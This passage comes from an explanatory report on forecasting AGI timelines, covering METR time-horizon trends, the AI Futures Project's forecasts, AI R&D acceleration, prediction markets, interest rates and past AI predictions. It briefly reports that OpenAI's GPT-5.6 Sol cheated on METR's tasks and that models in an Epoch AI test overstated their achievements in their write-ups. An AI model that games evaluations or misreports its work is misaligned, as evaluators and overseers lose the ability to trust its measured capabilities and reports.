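| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Much of the acceleration in the table is real, but the difference between the last two columns comes mostly from changing the tasks. With the revised tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but concedes that they probably measure something slightly different.

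The set also has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model when METR revised the tasks, ran from 170 to 729 minutes. That range spans about two doublings, or about eight months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

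When METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Only five tasks in the set are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A month later, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress at the faster rate. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

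METR published a new round in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states in its full title that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

METR warns against reading its task-length trend as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often post it online to suggest this. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole. The professionals METR timed also started each task without prior context. An employee who knows the code would often be faster, so an "eight-hour" task may take that employee less than a day.

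### From a trend to a date

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait for a longer horizon is

*d* × log₂(target / current).

In spring 2026 the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. Three working years are about 6,000 hours, or 10.9 doublings.

| Target at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
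|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | 5 months | 10 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 23 months | 40 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 44 months | 76 months |

In the top row, AI reaches day-long tasks between autumn 2026 and early 2027. LEAP's experts, surveyed the same spring, gave a median forecast of 2030 for that milestone, so they evidently weren't extrapolating the trend.

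The lower rows matter more for AGI. Starting from the 23-month figure, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds 17 months, while raising the target task length from one month to three years adds 21. Measuring more models can narrow down the doubling time. But nobody has data on how long a task an AI must handle before a company could do without its programmers, and it isn't obvious that task length is the right measure, so forecasters have to pick a target themselves.

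Forecasters also have to choose a success rate. A company might want 99% before it stops checking the work. On the illustrative curve above, where the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, the 99% horizon is 4.6 doublings shorter than the 80% horizon. Reaching a given task length at 99% would therefore take 18 months longer than at 80%, even on the fast trend. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks.

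METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If AI's horizon in some necessary skill is a tenth of its horizon in coding, that skill is 3.3 doublings behind, or 13 months on the fast trend and 23 months on the slow one.

### The argument over the shape of the curve

These extrapolations assume that task length doubles at a steady rate. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The forecast behind *AI 2027* nonetheless gave a lot of weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

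In June 2025 titotal, who later analysed the mistake in the LEAP survey, published a long critique of that forecast. The main objection was to this curve. If the next doubling takes *d* months, all the doublings there could ever be take

*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*d*.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, this curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, wherever it starts, so the current state of AI hardly affects the date. Starting from 3.1 hours, the horizon reaches 6,000 hours in 31 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, with a horizon of 11 seconds, it would take 40 months to reach 6,000 hours, nine months longer. If the horizon instead doubled steadily every 4.5 months, starting a thousand times lower would add nearly four years.

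Titotal also pointed out that the superexponential curve, extended backwards, didn't match METR's earlier measurements, and that even the model's steady curve sped up, because the model added a speed-up from AI's help with research. Titotal argued that the dates came largely from the authors' judgement about these choices, and that the simulations made that judgement look more rigorous than it was.

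Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted and corrected some of the errors but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that going from one-week to two-week projects probably takes more new skills than going from one-year to two-year projects, and that an AI as good as people at projects of any length would have no finite horizon. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish the 10% figure, which determines the forecast date.

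The AI Futures Project has since come close to agreeing. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons: it is unclear what horizon, if any, would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, which "can lead to vastly different predictions".

### What moved the AI Futures Project's dates

In December 2025 the project replaced the old forecast with the AI Futures Model. Like Davidson's model, it accounts for AI speeding up its own development. It uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective computation is needed to reach an "automated coder". The project defines this as AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers.

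| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. METR's revised tasks and several new models pointed to faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a new Anthropic model.

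In a plain exponential starting from 3.1 hours, Kokotajlo's two changes bring the date forward by 23 months, and roughly a third of that comes from the new target. (His actual median moved by about a year and a half, because the full forecasting model isn't a plain exponential.) So a good part of the revision came from his being impressed by an AI model. He may have been right to be impressed, but someone else could have used the same forecasting model and kept the old target.

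In August the authors added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers. They prefer uplift. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, which gives

wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

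This target is easier to pin down than a time horizon, but the present value is not. The authors cite several estimates of it. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers held fixed, they lead to quite different dates:

| Present uplift | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's trial with developers | Spring 2030 |
| 1.7 | Private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for research labour as a whole | August 2028 |
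| 2 | Kokotajlo's judgement | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | September 2027 |

The estimates at both ends of the table are unreliable. METR's trial compared developers' speed with and without AI, and METR (2026) now calls the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up, so the trial probably underestimates the speedup. Others now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long a task takes. At the other end, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

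The growth rate is just as uncertain. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Adjusting for one recent model that was above the company's long-term trend gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose "subjective sense" was that growth was slower. Moving from 3.5 months to 5 delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by six months.

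All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found surprising and somewhat encouraging. Their own forecasts differed more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070, all assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Three months later the project revised its forecasts again, mainly because of a METR report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to their models.

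METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The part of its analysis that outsiders can examine uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

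The result depends partly on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's internal models make that interpretation much harder to believe. He reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

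AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's own contribution to research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR agrees that causes other than AI's help probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not one of them. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration happening now.

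Nobody outside Anthropic can check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could speed up its competitors. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even with all the data. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

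### What a doubling would mean

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI research, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Researchers affect only one part of effective computation, the efficiency of algorithms. For effective computation to grow twice as fast, algorithms therefore have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so that speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times as much labour, with a lot of uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff informally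 report about twelve times.

The result of that argument depends heavily on the squaring step. If labour counted for two-thirds of research and experiments for one-third, the same step would give 2.8 to 5.2 instead of 4 to 9.

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7-fold, which is about 2 to the power 0.8. Raising METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 to the same power gives 1.2 and 2.4. As recently as August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

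So the model's forecast had been much too fast. Lifland and colleagues responded by adding several simpler extrapolations, this time for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
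| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid 2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of these methods draw on data from one company, and much of that data is what its employees say about themselves. Another problem is that the last row keeps only a small set of runs that the authors had thought unlikely and bases everything that follows on them. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, to match the slower pace then, the date moved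 later. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but could not reach strong conclusions. They also say that they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling may contain errors.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Within two weeks, another company, OpenAI, provided evidence by disclosing the loss of 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is the logarithmic score averaged over every token it predicts, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) hoped developers would adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

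*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The fitted loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. It fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

But the ratio is so high partly because the earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. OpenAI was getting its gains from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once.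 If so, the average over the whole period, only 0.04 to 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the future. Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve. Broader measures of ability, the ECI and METR's index, show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this difference, METR has hypothesized that models may vary in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

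### Speeding up research and doing it

The claims of a speed-up are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's October 2026 test, in which two leading models tried to invent a training method. They fell far short of a recent human one, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved. METR's November tasks had a similar result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful.

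These results are consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI that writes the code, runs the experiments and finds the bugs can make researchers many times faster while they still choose what to try. METR reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The test results are evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027, because that milestone requires AI to make good choices without human help. Extrapolating from today's speed-up assumes that AI that now helps with the checkable parts of research will become skilled at the rest by the forecast date. Epoch AI's test is one of the few direct checks on that assumption, but it covered only two models, both already on sale and weaker than those Anthropic's researchers have.

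## Forecasting platforms and financial markets

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on the judgement of a few authors. Forecasting platforms and markets combine the judgement of hundreds or thousands of people, and reward accurate forecasters with points or money.

On Metaculus, users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution for a question about a date. The site combines these into one forecast that gives recent entries more weight, so old forecasts that were never updated have little influence. When a question resolves, Metaculus grades each user with a version of the logarithmic score and compares the result with other users' scores. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* points out that this gives people a reason to keep their forecasts up to date. This incentive is weak for AGI questions, because nobody gets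 a score until the question resolves.

A prediction market combines people's forecasts through prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and it costs 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% sells. Trading stops when nobody wants to buy or sell at the current price, and people usually read that price as a probability. The traders who stake the most money therefore have the most influence on it.

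### Metaculus's forecasts since 2020

The median date for Metaculus's main AGI question, whose criteria include assembling a model car, has changed substantially. Sarma and colleagues give the starting figure, and 80,000 Hours gives the figures for 2025 and February 2026.

| When | Median date for AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | 5 to 6 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
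| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3 to 4 |

There is a standard way to test whether the forecasters were biased and whether anyone could have seen that the date would keep moving closer. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. If she expects to say 60% next month, she already has reason to say 60% today. If she says 30% today, she might think there is a one-in-three chance of news that would raise her forecast to 50% and a two-in-three chance of news that would lower it to 20%. The weighted average of those two forecasts is 30%, the same as her forecast today.

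This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2033, not to a median date. Someone who gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived will always have a median about 34 years away. Her median date moves a year later every year, though she may be perfectly calibrated.

In February 2026 Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Suppose that in 2020 it gave a 10% chance of arrival by the same date, which would fit a median of 2070. If forecasts are calibrated, at most 20% of those that start at 10% ever reach 50%. Half of the events whose forecasts reach 50% happen, so if more than 20% reached it, more than 10% of the events that started at 10% would happen.

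A calibrated forecaster would therefore make a climb like this at most 20% of the time, so it is unusual but not extraordinary. A crowd that habitually underestimated AI would make it more often, perhaps 60% of the time. Someone who had thought bias and calibration equally likely should then put the probability of bias at 75% or more. But if the 2020 forecast was 2% instead of 10%, the 20% limit falls to 4%, and the same calculation gives at least 94%. The 60% is also a guess. One path can't settle whether the crowd was biased, and a proper test would need many unrelated questions. The other forecasts that moved closer over the same years add little evidence, because everyone was reacting to the same news, such as the release of ChatGPT.

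The individual moves in the Metaculus median look less one-sided than its overall path. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. The median moved earlier around 17 of them and later around 13. If both directions were equally likely, at least 17 of 30 moves would be earlier about 29% of the time, though this is a rough check that ignores the size of the moves. Anyone who predicted in early 2025 that the date would keep getting closer was wrong for the next year.

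Some drift could also come from how often the platform's users update their forecasts and from changes in who those users are. If only a tenth of users revise their forecasts each month, surprising news takes many months to show up fully in the combined figure. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. If more of them joined after ChatGPT's release, the median could have moved without anyone changing their mind.

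### Bets on distant or catastrophic events

Prediction markets work badly for an event that may be decades away, even though betting real money should make people more careful. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if AGI has arrived by then, and a trader thinks the chance is 50%. If she can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar in 2050 is worth 31 cents to her now, so she will pay at most 15.5 cents for either side of the bet. On an exchange where the two sides together cost $1, she has no reason to trade while the price of the AGI contract is between 15.5 and 84.5 cents. An exchange can mostly fix this by paying interest on the money traders have staked.

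With so few people willing to trade, one rich participant can move the price. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may want to do this to influence what the public believes about timelines. In a busy market, other traders would profit by pushing the price back, but in this one they might have to wait until 2050 for their money.

Prices are also misleading when the event changes what money is worth. If AGI made everyone rich, an extra dollar might matter only a third as much to a trader as it does today. A trader who pays 25 cents for a contract worth $1 if AGI arrives would then either lose 25 cents or gain 75 cents that matter to her only as much as 25 cents does now. At a 50% chance of AGI, the two cancel out, so a market full of people who think AGI is as likely as not could settle at 25 cents.

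In the extreme case, a contract that pays if humanity goes extinct is worthless to the buyer, who would not be alive to collect, while the seller keeps the buyer's money if humanity survives. The contract's price would therefore be close to zero even if every trader expected extinction.

### What AGI should do to interest rates

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a way around this in early 2023. They looked at long-term real interest rates, the return lenders earn above inflation. A bet on these rates can pay off before AGI arrives, as soon as other investors start to expect it.

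People save so that they will have more to spend later. If they expect to be far richer in 20 years anyway, they have less reason to save. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason at all. Either way they lend less and try to borrow more, and interest rates rise until borrowers and lenders match. The textbook version is

r = ρ + σg,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to a mixture of lean and rich years, and ρ is how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for what transformative AI might do, gives 31%.

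If there were a 50% chance that everyone would die next year, someone who borrowed $10 at no interest would repay only $5 on average, so she should keep borrowing until the rate reached 100%.

Chow and colleagues calculated how much various forecasts of transformative AI, made at the end of 2022, should raise the 30-year real interest rate. They assumed a 15% probability that transformative AI would cause extinction, and economic growth of 30% a year if it did not.

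| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 forecast) | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The model Chow and colleagues use gives an interest rate of 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so they concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. If investors were wrong, anyone who foresaw a rise in rates could make a lot of money by betting against long-dated US government bonds, which would lose about $1 trillion in value if rates rose by three percentage points. Chow and colleagues don't think this reasoning applies to Metaculus or to play-money markets.

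Even if the method works, it provides almost no information about alignment. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% increases the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because people save less in both cases.

There is decent evidence for the mechanism under ordinary conditions. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the argument, uses inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89, and finds that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy. But none of this evidence comes from an economy growing at close to 30% a year.

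### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen considerably since then. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at an auction of that bond since 2001 (TipsWatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.92% on 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026).

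The 30-year rate is therefore about 1.4 points higher than at the end of 2022. If the whole rise came from growing expectations of transformative AI, it would correspond in the model to a little over a 20% chance of such AI by 2043. The shortest timelines imply a far higher rate. If investors agreed with Lifland and colleagues that AI will quite possibly beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028, and expected explosive growth to follow, the model would put the rate above 15%.

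The rise in yields has several other possible explanations. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) lists heavy government borrowing, expected rises in central bank rates, and almost $220 billion of bonds issued by large technology companies by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Companies' borrowing to build AI data centres can push up yields even if nobody expects AGI. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that this borrowing explains the rise. He blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields barely changed when AI shares fell sharply in early November. In October, however, yields fell sharply as investors moved from AI shares to the safety of government bonds, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026).

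More careful studies of how rates respond to AI news have produced results that fit the theory poorly. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. The result is statistically significant in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but with 30 days on either side it is not significant after correction for multiple tests. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied estimates of the real rate that investors expect in the long run. These estimates have risen by about one point since 2020, but over the days around AI releases they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

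The simplest explanation for the falls in bond yields is that impressive new models made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of catastrophe, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other possibilities. The gains from AI may go mostly to shareholders, while the people whose saving determines bond yields expect to be no richer, or even poorer. Wealthy shareholders may also save much of what they gain, which pushes yields down.

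Economists disagree about whether advanced AI would raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete to build up wealth before AI takes over most work, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In a later model by the same economist, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Central bankers also disagree. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised his estimate of the long-run rate because of higher productivity, while its chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down prices and leave room for lower rates.

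AGI could also arrive without 30% growth if regulation, the limits of robotics or slow-moving firms held the economy back. If growth were 4% instead of 2%, the real rate would be only two points higher under the textbook formula, and deficits or a change in central bank policy could easily hide that difference. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence about when AI will match skilled humans.

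People with short timelines may also be unable to correct the price if it is wrong. The US government bond market is worth about $32 trillion. Someone who bets against it may run out of money before other investors come to agree, and if a catastrophe came suddenly, those investors never would. Chow and colleagues reply that such a person can still gain by borrowing now and spending the money, even if rates never move. That is true, but few people can borrow enough to affect the world's interest rates.

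### Investment as a forecast

AI companies' spending is another indirect signal. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Companies wouldn't spend this much today unless they expected a great deal from AI, but much of the return could come from selling services that fall well short of AGI.

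Rivalry makes it hard to tell from companies' spending how likely they think AGI is. A company might be deciding whether to spend $100 billion on data centres that will pay off only if AGI arrives within a few years. If it has no competitors, and building now rather than later would bring in an extra $200 billion, the investment makes sense only if the chance of AGI is above 50%. But if a rival with AGI would destroy the company's existing business, worth $2 trillion, and the data centres would prevent this, the investment makes sense at any chance above 5%, so an outsider who sees only the spending can't tell whether the company thinks AGI is likely.

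Each company's spending also pressures the others to spend, so several could invest enormous sums even if none thought AGI likely. The biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts. Sarma and colleagues call this circular, because the forecasts help justify the spending and the spending then makes the forecasts look credible.

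## How past AI predictions have fared

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Until AGI arrives, the record can contain only wrong predictions and ones whose dates haven't passed. Forecasts of narrower things, such as a test score or a company's revenue, make a fairer record because some of them come true.

### The early optimists

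In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he had changed his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

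Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources for Open Philanthropy, concluded that the field was too optimistic between about 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how optimistic it was. Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to go on operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because machines would have less of an advantage there. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has other problems, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

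The famous early predictions about AI come from a few unusually bold people. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The most common answer therefore meant after 2022, and it hasn't turned out wrong, even though the survey dates from the period best known for hype.

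### Ninety-five dates

The standard study of such predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these dated predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which a probability distribution reached 50%, and the median expert's date when a group had made the prediction. Some predictions were for AI slightly weaker or stronger than human level, and he left their dates unchanged because there were about as many of each. He had to use his judgement on phrases like "during this century".

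The predicted dates varied widely, and experts were often 50 years apart. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). This fits the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. The data did not support another joke, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which the study could estimate the person's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

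Armstrong and Sotala's study became best known for its mistaken finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a date. In that column, "expert authority" meant that the date rested on an expert's intuition, so an expert who gave reasons was counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

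Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what the people did:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups do differ, although the data are sparse and the differences can't show which group is right. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that there is still good reason to doubt the experts, because they disagree widely, have often been wrong, and work on a problem that gives them no feedback. That seems right, since experts' predictions can differ from other people's and still be inaccurate.

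Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked similar to the whole set, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same flaws as the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predict that AI is 10, 20 or 30 years away. By 2015, six of these twelve groups have turned out wrong. Three of the six had said 10 years, two had said 20 and one had said 30, so ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of the whole set. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time horizons on average than the full set, and if they don't, the older and newer predictions must differ in some way.

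The database is also a poor sample of opinion. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of its predictions come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who make public statements predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. This may be because people who think AI is 200 years away seldom publish that view.

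The clustering is weaker evidence against forecasters than it seems, because a median date can keep moving later and still be well calibrated. A repeated prediction that AGI is about the same number of years away could also be wrong for 50 years and then come true. Someone who said "16 to 25 years" in 2010 was predicting 2026 to 2035, which includes Metaculus's current median of April 2030.

### The 2022 tournament

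The best test of forecasts about AI milestones began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, working partly in teams that wrote up their reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They hoped participants who disagreed would persuade one another, but this mostly didn't happen. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

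By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had put on four AI results. Three are benchmark scores: MATH (math competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The last two columns show scores under the logarithmic rule, where lower is better.

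| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.8 | 2.5 |

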